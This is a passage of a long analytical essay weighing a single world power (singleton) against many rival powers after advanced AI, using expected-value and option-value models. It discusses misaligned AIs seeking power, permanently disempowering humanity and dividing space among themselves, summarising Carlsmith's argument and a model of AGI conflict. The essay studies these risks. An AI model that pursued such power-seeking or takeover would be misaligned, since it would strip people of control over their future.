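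If Kant is right, the anarchy after a collapse may not give civilisation much chance to recover either. Suppose a bad singleton lasts 1,000 years on average and each bad year cancels one good year. If half of all collapses destroyed civilisation for good, the break-even p would rise from 10 to about 13 per cent.

The objections are strongest against a human regime in its early decades, while it still depends on people who can disagree, defect or die. All but one are much weaker against a misaligned AI that has already defeated every challenger. The exception is that an unforeseen shock could still end the AI's rule, but there might be nobody left to benefit.

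### Permanence without a singleton

According to *What is lock in*, Riedel has defined lock-in as an AGI singleton whose values do not change. *AGI and Lock-in*, which he co-wrote, uses a broader definition, in which a feature of the world becomes locked in when its long-run outcome was really uncertain and some event leaves far fewer possibilities. This definition does not require a single ruler. One country could apply the four steps within its own borders, and if it could hold its share of world power, its constitution might last as long as a singleton's.

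Two countries could also use the steps to enforce an unbreakable treaty like the one discussed earlier. Each side would need proof that all of the other's military and police AIs were loyal to the treaty, which would require a way to read an AI's goals from its neural weights. MacAskill thinks this is possible in principle and attractive to both sides, because they would avoid the losses of a war.

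His most striking example is space settlement. Defence is dominant when holding territory is much easier than conquering it. On Earth this has never lasted. New weapons eventually overcame castles and trenches, for example. It might last between star systems, in which case whoever first settled one could keep it indefinitely. The first division of space would then largely determine the final one, apart from trade and gifts. If settlers could claim whatever they reached, the groups with the most power at the start would hold it permanently, and if star systems were auctioned, the richest groups would. MacAskill thinks this first division could come soon after an intelligence explosion. He estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

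In such a world nobody could be supreme, and wars of conquest would be pointless, so the recurring danger of a multipolar world might almost disappear. But no outside army could free the subjects of a tyrant who held one star system, the way outside armies ended Nazi rule in Germany. The example of other societies might still help to end the tyranny, unless the tyrant blocked their signals or designed subjects who did not care.

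If decent groups held part of space, its division would be bad for only some of its inhabitants. Several misaligned AIs could do worse by taking all of it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has given a widely discussed argument that AI could permanently disempower humanity. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he expects aligned systems to be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. He argues that some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people, because power is useful for almost any goal, and that their power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost all control. Carlsmith's original version put this before 2070, and some critics doubt that powerful enough systems will exist by then.

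The argument does not require a single AI to win. Carlsmith compares our position to that of chimpanzees, who have no say in the future even though no single person or government rules the world. Many AI systems of similar ability could compete and bargain while people had no part in the outcome. He thinks humanity's position would be precarious if nearly all of the most capable systems sought power in ways people did not intend and drove most scientific and economic growth.

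### Would several AIs be safer than one?

The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue in a draft of *The Polarity Problem* that humanity is less likely to lose its power if there are several superintelligences. Suppose that each new AGI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. If one defeats all the others, there is a 10 per cent chance that it will be aligned, but if many survive, about a tenth of them will be. Humanity might do well even if most AGIs are not aligned, much as small states often gain influence by joining coalitions.

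If each of ten AGIs has an independent 10 per cent chance of being aligned, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one is, and with fifty AGIs it is over 99 per cent. But developers tend to use similar methods, so the chances are correlated. If they all use a method that has a 10 per cent chance of working and otherwise fails for everyone, the chance of having even one aligned AGI is 10 per cent, however many there are. Making the systems more varied would reduce this correlation, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that it might also make it harder to align them all with the same strategy.

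Their hope for coalitions is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. In their model, AGIs never settle conflicts by bargaining, because the leader would still gain by attacking after a rival made concessions. If powerful systems can't trust each other's promises, people would have even less reason to trust promises made to them. If the systems can bargain, they might agree to share the world and leave humanity out. Wu suggests that rival AIs would stop one another from exterminating people when extermination would help a competitor. This might well save lives, but it would not return any power to humanity.

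The model itself says something about permanence. It has three important quantities: the lag between the first AGI and the second (LT), the time needed to prepare an attack (AT) and the time needed to prepare a defence (DT). The first AGI attacks as soon as it can, and it becomes the only one if

AT < LT + DT

The time an AGI needs to develop far enough to attack or defend does not affect the outcome, because it is the same for both AGIs. If the second AGI arrives 15 days after the first, an attack takes about 30 days and a defence about 3, the second AGI has its defence ready around day 18, and the chance of a single winner is only about 0.3 per cent. If the lag is 60 days and an attack takes 6, a single winner is almost certain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suspect that attackers have the advantage in computer security when neither side has invested much. If each side finds one flaw in the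 defender's system, the two flaws are probably different, so the attacker can still use the one it found. Heavy investment may shift the advantage to the defender, who can eventually find and repair nearly all of the flaws.

In the model, a completed defence stops all future attacks. The multipolar outcome is therefore as permanent as the division of the stars, and anyone without a defence by then remains excluded. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein do not apply the model to a conflict between AGIs and humans, which they expect to be more like a conventional war. They tentatively prefer several AGIs to one, but concede that people could become casualties of endless fighting among them, and that if such fighting were likely enough, gambling once on a single AGI might be safer.

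The possibility of permanent rule by several misaligned AIs lowers the break-even p, as conquest by a permanent tyranny did in the earlier model. Suppose half of the catastrophes that end a multipolar world lead to a permanent state as bad as a bad singleton, and the other half lead to extinction. If each bad year cancels one good year, the break-even p falls from 55 to about 32 per cent.

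## Option value and the case for not deciding yet

Humanity could wait to decide whether to found a singleton, though the comparison so far has mostly treated the choice as now or never. Option value is the extra worth of a choice that keeps other choices open until people know more. It can make a multipolar world the better choice today even if a singleton would be safer and probably good.

### Forests and ring roads

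Economists developed the idea to assess projects that destroy natural environments. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about a project's environmental costs can, in some important cases, lower its expected net benefit enough to justify restricting it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied plans for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages choose irreversible projects too often, even if they don't mind risk.

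The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, contains a two-period version of this problem. A government can clear a forest for farming now, which is irreversible, or leave it standing and decide again later. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that farmland is worth 60 in each period and the standing forest is worth 20 in the first. In the second period, the forest is equally likely to turn out to be worth 150, perhaps because biologists have found a valuable gene in it, or only 10.

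Clearing the forest now brings 60 + 60 = 120. Keeping it for good brings 20 plus an average of 80, or 100 in all, so a government that had to decide once would clear it. But a government that waits can keep the forest if it proves valuable and clear it if it doesn't, which brings an average of 20 + (150 + 60)/2 = 125, more than clearing it now.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated the original model and defined option value as the value of information to someone who has already decided to wait, which here is 105 − 80 = 25. This value can never be negative, because a better-informed choice is on average at least as good as a less informed one. The OECD counts only the gain over the best decision available without waiting. Here that gain is 125 − 120 = 5, but it can be negative. If farmland were worth 70 a period, clearing now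 would bring 140 and waiting only 130. A positive option value in Fisher's sense is therefore a reason to wait, but other reasons can outweigh it.

### Why many powers keep more options open

The argument for pluralism treats founding a singleton, like clearing a forest, as hard to reverse. A multipolar world can still become a singleton later, but a singleton, especially one with AI enforcers, may never become multipolar again. People will also probably know more later about which kinds of world order are good and how to build machines that reliably uphold one.

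The option value argument against a singleton is stronger the more permanent the singleton would be. According to *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, an EA Forum post, reversibility is a matter of degree that depends on how far an effect would fade by itself and how far people could undo it if they tried. A world body that relied on human officials and soldiers would be easier to undo than one whose enforcers were machines, so the argument against it is weaker.

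A multipolar world can also lead to irreversible losses. Rivals who postpone choosing a world order might destroy themselves before they choose one. The OECD makes a similar point about climate policy, where postponing action avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming.

The option to found a singleton might expire, too. Bostrom suggests that the transition to technological maturity, the point at which technology is close to the best that is feasible, might offer "the last and best chance" to form one. If humanity split into competing factions during that transition, nobody might be able to reunite them. This would matter less if the factions had settled different star systems that were easy to defend.

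### A model of waiting

The break-even model can include these considerations if a multipolar world becomes a singleton at a yearly rate s, and if p1 is the chance that this later singleton is good. If W1 is the worth of the later singleton when it forms, the worth of waiting is:

W_wait = (v_M + s × W1) / (d + h + s)

Each year of waiting yields v_M. The wait ends when a singleton forms (s), when the rivals suffer an unrecoverable catastrophe (h), or when the future ends for unrelated reasons (d).

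On the usual figures, h is 0.1 per cent, d is 0.01 per cent, a singleton is perfectly secure and a bad one is worthless. Suppose also that s is 2 per cent, which means an average wait of fifty years, and that p1, the later singleton's chance of being good, is 80 per cent. The later singleton is then worth 8,000 good years, and waiting is worth (1 + 160)/0.0211, or about 7,630. A singleton founded today is worth 10,000 good years multiplied by its chance of being good, so acting now is better only if that chance exceeds about 76 per cent. The threshold is slightly below 80 per cent because there is a 5 per cent chance that the world doesn't survive until the later founding.

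As a rule of thumb, waiting is better if the rivals' chance of surviving until the later founding is greater than today's odds divided by the later odds. If today's odds are 50 per cent and the later odds are 80, the rivals need about a 62 per cent chance of surviving, so waiting is better until the hazard h reaches about 1.2 per cent a year. At a hazard of 0.1 per cent, the odds would only have to improve from 50 to about 52 per cent to justify waiting fifty years.

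The table gives the minimum chance of being good that a singleton founded today would need to be a better choice than waiting for one with an 80 per cent chance.

| Average wait | Hazard 0.01% a year | Hazard 0.1% a year | Hazard 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 80% | 79% | 73% |
| 50 years | 80% | 76% | 53% |
| 200 years | 79% | 67% | 27% |
| 1,000 years | 75% | 43% | 8% |
| 10,000 years | 60% | 15% | 2% |

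Waiting a few decades loses little unless the world is extremely dangerous, while waiting thousands of years makes sense only if the world is already fairly safe. The arrival of superintelligence could temporarily raise the hazard to 1 per cent a year, well above the earlier estimates for war, even if half of all wars as large as the Second World War were unrecoverable. If the wait began with another race, carrying the 15 per cent risk of catastrophe that Roussel and colleagues assume, the threshold for a fifty-year wait would fall from 76 to about 65 per cent. However, a state that wanted to found a singleton now might have to win the same race, in which case the risk would apply to both options.

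The case for waiting is stronger if a bad singleton is worse than extinction. If each year under a bad singleton cancels one good year, a singleton with even odds of being good is worth zero. Waiting for odds of 80 per cent is then better at any hazard, assuming that every catastrophe among rivals ends in extinction. If every catastrophe instead ended in a tyranny as bad as the bad singleton, waiting would again be better only at hazards below 1.2 per cent.

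### What has to be true for waiting to help

The improving odds are only an assumption in the model. The OECD notes that if ignorance cannot be resolved, delay gains nothing. Arrow and Fisher assumed what Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls "independent learning", in which information arrives with time whether or not anybody undertakes the project. Some knowledge about singletons would arrive this way. Over fifty years, engineers could find out how well AI systems keep the goals they start with, and philosophers and voters could go on arguing about what those goals should be. But nobody can observe how a world government with machine enforcers would treat its subjects until one exists. A single country that handed its police over to AI would provide some of the evidence, and would do less harm if it went wrong.

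The information must also be able to change the decision. Suppose the odds of a good singleton are either 20 or 80 per cent, and research will show which. If a bad singleton is merely worthless, the break-even p is 9 per cent, so people who can only take the singleton or leave it would found it in both cases, and the research is useless to them. If each bad year cancels a good one, the research is worth a great deal. Founding a singleton at today's average odds of 50 per cent is then worth nothing, and a permanently multipolar world is worth about 909 good years. People who learned the odds first, and founded a singleton only if the odds were 80 per cent, could expect about 3,450 good years, before allowing for the danger of waiting.

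Research could also improve the odds of choosing well. If there were two possible constitutions, one good and one terrible, and nobody could tell them apart, choosing today would give a 50 per cent chance of getting the good one. A test that was right four times out of five would raise that chance to 80 per cent.

Waiting for better knowledge helps only if someone can act on it. A government can decide what to do with its own forest, but nobody has that control over the world order. If rivals cannot choose together, one of them may choose for everyone. The rate s covers every way a singleton might form, including a seizure of power by the first project to build superintelligence. Suppose a singleton founded by agreement would have an 80 per cent chance of being good, but one founded by seizure only 20 per cent. If more than about 46 per cent of later singletons came from seizures, founding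 one now with an even chance of its being good would beat waiting. The option might also lapse, leaving the rivals in their usual danger permanently. If it were as likely to lapse as to be used in any year, the chance of a good singleton needed to justify acting now would fall from 76 to 44 per cent.

William MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) proposes ways to keep the choice open. He wants to delay the large-scale use of resources in space. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country that grabbed these resources first could outgrow all the others without fighting. He suggests that limits might apply only once the space economy reached, say, 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's. He would also like to slow the intelligence explosion, because that would postpone many irreversible decisions at once.

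MacAskill admits that slowing down faces a prisoner's dilemma. If the United States slows down, China may speed up in the hope of overtaking it, and vice versa. He is still fairly hopeful, because an economy that doubled every six months would frighten the leaders of both countries, and because each would probably discover any cheating by the other. The dilemma would then repeat, which makes cooperation much easier. This argument seems plausible for power stations and chip factories, which are hard to hide. It is less plausible for software improvements, which MacAskill expects to be difficult to regulate and which might give a state a decisive lead before anybody could respond.

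Keeping the option open is thus a coordination problem of a kind Bostrom thinks rivals solve badly. If they could solve it, they would also show that they had less need for a singleton.

People must also want to use what they have learned. Whoever holds power in fifty years may know much more and care less about everyone else. Even without such a ruler, values will change. It is hard to tell progress from corruption in advance, since either would lead later generations to reject some current beliefs. A person who is certain of today's values will see any change as a loss and discount p1 accordingly. The case for waiting is strongest for people who think their own values may be mistaken.

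### Bostrom's advice and the long reflection

Bostrom imagines a fully reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, he writes, they might choose a future that seemed best at the time but was dismally flawed. He therefore sees great option value in preserving, and if possible improving, humanity's ability to recognise value and steer towards it. That requires better judgement, more technology and resources, a much greater ability to solve global coordination problems, and values that survive the process uncorrupted.

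This advice doesn't clearly favour either side. Uncorrupted values and better judgement may be easier to protect where no single power controls what people hear, but Bostrom expects a singleton to provide the ability to coordinate. He also warns against remaining in a state just because it seems sustainable. He compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air, which could save fuel by hovering but would crash when the fuel ran out, so it does better to burn fuel faster and reach space. If the hazard among rivals stays constant, a long wait is like hovering, and the question is whether people are learning enough in the meantime to get out of danger.

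The long reflection is the most ambitious form of waiting. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord describes humanity first reaching existential security, then taking its time to consider what it truly wants, and only then setting out to achieve it. According to *For A Deep Reflection*, a blog essay in favour of the idea, the choice that follows is the most important humanity will ever make. Ord proposes that the reflection last centuries or more, Hilary Greaves and colleagues suggest perhaps tens of thousands of years in a research agenda, and MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million. At a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity would almost certainly not survive the longer reflections, which is why Ord puts security first.

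Critics doubt that the phases can come in that order. Stocker (2020) asks in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* whether humanity could remove existential risks without first making momentous and irreversible decisions, such as settling space. The EA Forum's entry *Long reflection* describes a related objection that reducing existential risk and keeping moral options open constantly conflict, so neither can simply come first. For example, a global surveillance system might both prevent engineered pandemics and make later reforms impossible.

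The harshest critic of the long reflection is the economist Robin Hanson. *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021) argues that ordinary social change is already irreversible in practice, because within a few decades many small choices add up to changes that are enormously expensive to undo. Preventing such change for centuries would take far more intrusive control than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and the body in charge would in effect be a world government. Hanson also expects people to get used to a static world. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it, perhaps forever.

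Ord partly answers Hanson's objection. He guesses that existential security needs only a minimum of binding international rules, enough to stop actors in one or two countries from endangering everyone, and he worries that a world run as one big country could bring global tyranny. The objection is therefore much stronger against a reflection that tries to stop all irreversible change than against one that postpones a short list of steps, such as settling other stars. But Ord's examples of steps to postpone include genetic changes to human biology, which parents and clinics could make without any state's help. Preventing those would take much more than a minimum of rules.

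A protected world might also learn little. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, another essay on the EA Forum, cites Japan, where centuries of shutting out most of the world led to no great advance. One country is weak evidence, and moral insight may not depend on competition as technology does. The essay replies that some moral truths may depend on facts. For instance, people may have to see what happens when others are free to choose before they can know what autonomy is worth.

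### Viatopia

MacAskill has since proposed a more general goal, viatopia. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines it as a transitional society that is heading for a nearly ideal future, even if nobody in it yet knows what that future would be. The long reflection is one version of it. MacAskill compares humanity to lost travellers who don't know where they should end up but know they should climb to higher ground. He rejects utopianism, the pursuit of an ideal final society, because every generation's ideal has looked terrible to its descendants. He also doubts that solving the most urgent problems one by one is enough, since superintelligence will raise many huge problems at once and people will need some way to rank them.

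His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, very low catastrophic risk and decision-making in which better arguments win over time. It also includes "preserving optionality" and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. The last two items are in tension, because arrangements that are hard to overturn close off some futures, even if their purpose is to keep others open. He does not specify in the list whether one power or many should maintain these arrangements.

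In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib call both viatopia and the long reflection "faint-heartedly liberal", because these proposals sound liberal in the abstract but risk becoming illiberal in practice. Goldstein and Salib would rather rely indefinitely on markets and democracy, suitably adapted. They compare today's pessimists to Karl Marx, who saw real dangers in industrial capitalism but did not foresee how liberal societies would respond to them. They expect liberal societies to adapt to space as well. The first owners there need not keep control, because trade moves resources to whoever can use them best, and democracies can break up monopolies, as the United States did with Standard Oil.

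Goldstein and Salib also draw on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that much of the knowledge in an economy is tacit, so people reveal it only by choosing among real products at real prices. On a stronger version of this view, the knowledge doesn't exist until they choose. If the same is true of knowledge about what makes a good society, people would learn less from centuries of debate than from many societies living in different ways. This would be a reason to keep a multipolar world without planning any final decision.

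But the comparison with Marx has a weakness. A government could overrule Standard Oil, while none could overrule a country or company that gained a decisive strategic advantage, and machine enforcers might let it keep whatever it had claimed. Goldstein and Salib accept that liberal institutions may have to change radically, for example because AI voters would be easy to copy. They do not claim that these institutions will survive unchanged.

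### A singleton that waits

A careful singleton could itself keep options open by ending war and the AI race, forbidding irreversible steps, letting its member societies live differently, and making the final choice only after long inquiry. MacAskill considers a similar idea, in which a leading country or coalition might use its lead to slow AI development. He warns that such plans could leave one extremely powerful entity in charge and make autocracy more likely. He therefore prefers a lead by democratic countries that balance one another, a fully global project, or a single country in which power is widely spread.

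The waiting model shows how trustworthy such a caretaker would have to be. Suppose it removes the hazard, waits fifty years on average, and then either founds or becomes a permanent order with an 80 per cent chance of being good. If it never betrays its purpose, it is worth about 8,010 good years, against 7,630 for waiting among rivals. It is therefore better only if its chance of turning permanently bad instead of completing its task is below about 5 per cent. If a permanently bad caretaker is as bad as a good order is good, the limit is under 2 per cent. In a much more dangerous multipolar world, with a hazard of 1 per cent a year and a bad caretaker valued at zero, the limit rises to about a third.

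In MacAskill and Hadshar's illustration, each national leader has a 20 per cent chance of trying to set up an autocracy. On that figure, a caretaker under one leader would fail the 5 per cent test, but it would pass easily if four independent leaders had to act together to corrupt it. A charter that expired on a fixed date might lower the risk further if someone could enforce the expiry. But the caretaker would also have to come to power peacefully. At a hazard of 0.1 per cent, a 5 per cent chance that the attempt to install it set off an unrecoverable war would cancel its whole advantage over waiting, even if it never abused its power.

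## Whether rival powers correct each other's mistakes

Waiting helps only if people learn something in the meantime, and many defenders of a multipolar world believe that people learn through rivalry between powers. On this view, several powers find out which institutions work and push one another to drop the ones that don't, whereas a single power would keep its mistakes. The idea comes mainly from the philosopher Karl Popper, the economist Friedrich Hayek and the physicist David Deutsch. Popper and Hayek were writing about states and markets, and their arguments may not apply to a world order.

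### The argument from fallibility

Fallibilism is the view that people can be mistaken in anything they think or do. Deutsch observes in Nautilus' *Why It's Good To Be Wrong* (2013) that almost everyone accepts this in the abstract without seriously believing it. People who accept that experts can be wrong still look for the expert most likely to be right and then obey him as if he were infallible. Deutsch would rather ask whether an idea has survived serious attempts to find errors in it. He takes this from Popper, who thought that no source of knowledge is reliable and that people should instead look for ways to detect and eliminate error.

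Popper applied the same thought to politics in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Philosophers since Plato had asked who should rule. Popper wanted to ask instead how to set up a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers without violence, a question he restated in *From the archives* (1988), an article for *The Economist*. Voting them out is the simplest answer. He based his case on the evil of dictatorship rather than the goodness of democracy, and he didn't claim that majorities are usually right. He thought even a benevolent dictator would do wrong by taking away everyone else's responsibility. Elections are not enough, because a majority can be tyrannical. In a passage from the book that appears in Club Troppo's *Rules for revolution and the use of force* (2010), Popper imagines everyone under six feet tall voting that everyone taller should pay all the taxes.

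The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes what Popper called piecemeal social engineering, in which reformers change one institution at a time, watch what happens and adjust. He thought that planners who remake a whole society at once cannot tell which change caused which effect. They also need so much power that they tend to silence the critics who could have pointed out their mistakes, and when people fail to fit the plan, the planners try to remake the people. Founding a singleton would be about the largest change anyone could make to a society, and there would be no second world to compare it with.

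Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, added that much of what a planner needs to know never exists in one place. Somebody knows that a machine is idle, and a shipper knows which vessels are sailing half empty. Statistics leave out such details because they lump together things that differ in place and quality. A market uses this knowledge without gathering it in one place. If tin becomes scarce anywhere in the world, its price rises, and thousands of people use less of it without knowing why.

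Put together and applied to a world order, the argument runs as follows:

1. Any ruler, constitution or set of values may be mistaken, including whatever seems best at the time.
2. People discover most mistakes only by trying things, comparing results and listening to critics.
3. Much of the knowledge they need is scattered among them, and no central body can gather it all.
4. A good political order must therefore protect the means of finding and correcting mistakes, including a way to remove the people in charge.
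5. A singleton can defeat any challenge to its supremacy, so no outsider can correct it, and its own people can correct it only as far as it lets them.
6. Founding a singleton therefore risks making its mistakes permanent, however good its founders are.

Deutsch gives the fourth step great weight. In a line on the quotation site Quotewise, he wonders whether all of morality might follow from the single duty to leave people able to correct their mistakes. Few people in the debate about singletons would reject any of the first four steps outright. The fifth deserves more scrutiny because it assumes that a singleton would not let its people correct it.

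### Can a singleton correct itself?

Popper's test is whether people can dismiss their rulers, and people under a singleton might be able to. In Bostrom's democratic world republic, the republic is supreme, not whoever holds office. Similarly, no domestic body can overrule the British Parliament, yet British voters regularly remove governments. The democracies Popper praised were each a single state with one highest authority, so his theory doesn't need several sovereign powers.

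Popper was even wary of too many competitors. In the 1988 article he opposed proportional representation because it multiplies parties and leads to coalitions, in which voters can't tell whom to blame. He preferred two large parties, since a party that clearly loses has to rethink its ideas. The comparison with world politics is loose, but a world of many powers has a similar weakness. When emissions rise or an arms race speeds up, each government can blame the others, which its citizens cannot vote out.

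In the break-even model, a working system of dismissal would greatly increase the value of a singleton. In the earlier example, a singleton that was certain to start well was still worth nothing, because it had a 0.01 per cent chance each year of turning permanently bad and a bad singleton was assumed to be as bad as a good one is good. If its people can correct it every time it turns bad, within a century on average, it is worth about 9,800 good years, or about 9,600 if it starts badly. The multipolar world is worth 909. The founders could therefore be wrong about what is good, as long as they were right about how to keep the singleton correctable.

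The founders could also be wrong about whether the means of correction will last. If those means either last or fail immediately and leave a permanently bad singleton, the founders need about a 55 per cent chance that they last, the same as the break-even p for a good singleton when no correction is possible. The founders would still be gambling, but on a constitution's mechanisms, which may be easier to judge than a ruler's values.

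There is reason to doubt that the machinery would last under a singleton. A government that loses an election usually leaves, partly because soldiers and officials would refuse to keep it in power and other countries would object. Under a singleton there would be no other countries, and the soldiers might be machines. Machines could in principle enforce an election result as faithfully as anything else, as in the *AGI and Lock-in* scheme. But they would have to obey the count and not the government that maintained them, and that government would have every opportunity to change what they obeyed.

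In *Multipolar AI is Underrated* (2025), Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds work on decentralised AI, argues that an organisation with ultimate power sets off intense competition for control of it. She adds that this competition often favours ruthless people. This is a serious problem for any singleton run by humans, but national governments face it too, and some have contained it for centuries.

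Elections also don't correct mistakes that voters share. Nearly everyone in a country may believe something false until they see another country do better without believing it. Even when elections do correct mistakes, they can be slow and expensive. Popper's criterion for political systems is whether rulers can be replaced without violence, and Kuypers, in a newsletter on the subject, proposes also considering how hard it is to replace them. A world republic might pass Popper's test but still make rulers hard to replace, because a billion dissatisfied people could be a small minority of the electorate.

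George Soros, the financier who named his foundations after Popper's open society, went further in a 2006 speech. He said that any world government was bound to be repressive, however liberal its founding principles, because all government interferes with individual freedom. But that reasoning counts equally against the national governments he wanted to keep.

A consistent fallibilist also has to decide whether the rules for correcting mistakes should themselves be open to change. Popper thought that no majority, however large, should be entitled to abandon the rule of law that lets people dismiss a government, so he would make that permanent. Deutsch instead says that traditions such as free speech and elections survive because people keep criticising them and sometimes improve them, as when they extended the vote. A singleton that locked in only the power to remove rulers would satisfy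 Popper. But somebody would have to specify who votes and how to count the votes, and a rule that is sensible for humans might be absurd in a world where minds can copy themselves.

Hayek's argument has a similar gap. It supports having many decision-makers connected by prices, but they could all live under one sovereign power. A world republic could have markets, and Bostrom warns against assuming that every singleton would be as rigid and meddlesome as a large human bureaucracy. Hayek's argument does count against a singleton that tried to plan everything, though less than it once did, because an AI planner could put a copy of itself wherever a decision was needed and work from raw records instead of statistics. It would still have to find out what people want, which Hayek thought only they know. He also wrote that economic problems arise only from change, so a planner could make its task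 easier by allowing less change.

### What rivals do for one another

Bostrom lists ways that other states limit the damage a bad state can do, and he concedes that none of them would operate in a bad singleton. These checks depend on conditions that advanced AI could alter.

| How other states limit the damage | Past example | Between powers that rely on AI |
|---|---|---|
| They overtake the bad state | The Soviet economy fell behind the West, which pushed its leaders towards reform | Works only while falling behind is a danger to the rulers |
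| They invade or intervene | Tanzania's army drove out the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin in 1979 | Very dangerous if the bad state has weapons of mass destruction, and hopeless if defence is much easier than attack |
| They take in its people | About three million people left East Germany before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961 | Costs rulers little if machines do the work and the fighting |
| Their ideas and technology reach it | Wheat that breeders developed in Mexico raised India's harvests in the 1960s | Works well, but dangerous techniques spread in the same way |
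| They set a better example | China's reformers studied Singapore and Japan after 1978 | Fails if the regime controls what its people see or want |

Most of these pressures worked because rulers needed their people. East Germany built the Wall because it was losing doctors, engineers and factory workers. A state whose machines did all the work could be rich whether it let its citizens leave or kept them in. If the powers were misaligned AIs, rivalry might still correct their mistakes about physics or strategy, since those mistakes would put them at a disadvantage. It would not correct their goals, because an AI that cares nothing for people is not making a mistake by its own standards.

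The spread of ideas is the strongest item on the list, because copying a good idea takes little effort and doesn't require the consent of whoever had it. Suppose that ten powers each try a different way of governing AI, and that each way has an independent 10 per cent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is then about 65 per cent, and the other powers can copy it. A singleton could run the same ten trials in ten regions, but it would decide which trials to allow, and it would probably be reluctant to let a region try to live outside its control.

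Rivalry also rewards whatever helps a power win, which may not be what makes it good. According to a Times Higher Education review of Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity*, he attributes the dominance of the West to its openness to criticism and innovation, not to geography. He contrasts Athens, an open society, with Sparta, a closed one that suppressed change. Sparta contributed almost nothing to the arts and sciences, but its citizens trained for war from childhood while an enslaved people farmed the land, and it won the Peloponnesian War.

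Open societies did better in the twentieth century, although they needed the Soviet Union's help in the Second World War. A handful of wars is too little evidence to show that competition favours open societies, and the connection between openness and strength may not last. Openness made countries strong because free scientists invented more and free workers produced more. If AI systems came to do most of the inventing, a closed society might invent just as fast, and competition would no longer favour the open one. Bostrom's worry that evolution may favour the wrong traits applies here to whole societies.

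### When the first mistake is the last

People can learn by trial and error only if they survive their errors. Deutsch quotes the physicist John Wheeler, who said that "our whole problem is to make the mistakes as fast as possible", but adds that a mistake in a military or surgical operation can kill. He recommends making mistakes in theory or in the laboratory where possible, which Popper described as letting "our theories die in our place". He accepts that people can't always do this, for example when an enemy is about to attack.

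Nielsen calls the deadliest kind of Bostrom's black balls a "recipe for ruin". Fixing problems as they appear, the usual practice, has been slow even for some inventions that gave plenty of warning. Leaded petrol, which Nielsen mentions along with asbestos and climate change, went on sale in 1923, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Scientific evidence and the example of countries that had managed without lead brought about the change, and no world government was necessary. But it took almost a century, during which lead damaged children's brains, though it could not end civilisation.

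With a deadlier technology, learning from the first accident may come too late. Suppose people will create twenty dangerous inventions, and each will cause one serious accident before they learn to control it. If each accident has a 1 per cent chance of being unrecoverable, humanity has an 82 per cent chance of getting through all twenty. If each has a 10 per cent chance, humanity's chance of getting through them all falls to 12 per cent, however quickly people learn from the accidents they survive.

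Having many powers can make this worse. Suppose an experiment would destroy the world, and ten powers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them runs it is about 65 per cent. Bostrom and two colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. The arithmetic is the same as for the ten ways of governing AI, except that one failure is now enough to ruin everyone, whereas in that example one success was enough to benefit everyone. Whether diversity is an advantage or a danger therefore depends on whether people can copy the best result and contain the worst.

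A singleton facing the same experiment would make one judgement instead of ten, so the rivals would be safer only if the singleton were more than six times as likely to misjudge as any one of them. That is possible if it had silenced its critics. Among rivals, one power's scientists could warn all the others, as the biologists who gave up work on mirror bacteria tried to do, and the ten judgements would then not be independent. Such a warning works when nobody gains much by ignoring it.

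### Making mistakes survivable

Several recent defences of a multipolar world respond to this objection with proposals to make errors less deadly. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued for speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack, which he calls defensive acceleration. His examples include better ventilation against airborne disease and software that can be mathematically proven secure. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend preparing institutions to absorb harms that nobody can fully predict, an approach they call resilience. They oppose restricting AI to a few trusted developers, because this would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

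Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, which would give institutions time to adapt. Their case is much weaker if Nielsen is right that superintelligence will speed up dangerous discoveries. Nielsen also points out that a defence against every simple weapon isn't guaranteed, and nobody has found a reliable one against nuclear missiles. Defensive technology is worth having either way, since a singleton also has to survive accidents. It is a reason to prefer rivals only if it reduces the hazard more among them than under a singleton, which is plausible because rivals have more to fear from attack.

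Better defences have a drawback for the fallibilist, however, because rivals correct each other partly by being able to threaten each other. If no power can harm another, nobody can invade a tyranny, and a tyranny that falls behind has less to fear. Buterin's programme would leave correction to ideas, emigration and example. These mechanisms are gentler, but they are also the ones that a regime with AI censors and AI workers could most easily block.

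Duettmann thinks institutions could divide power the way some secure computer systems do, so that the whole is resilient even though its parts can fail. Her model is the seL4 microkernel, a small program at the core of an operating system that lets each component reach only the parts of memory it has explicit permission to use. An attacker who breaks into one component therefore gains only that component's authority. Mathematicians have proved that the isolation holds, and autonomous systems built on seL4 withstood attack in a challenge run by the American defence research agency DARPA.

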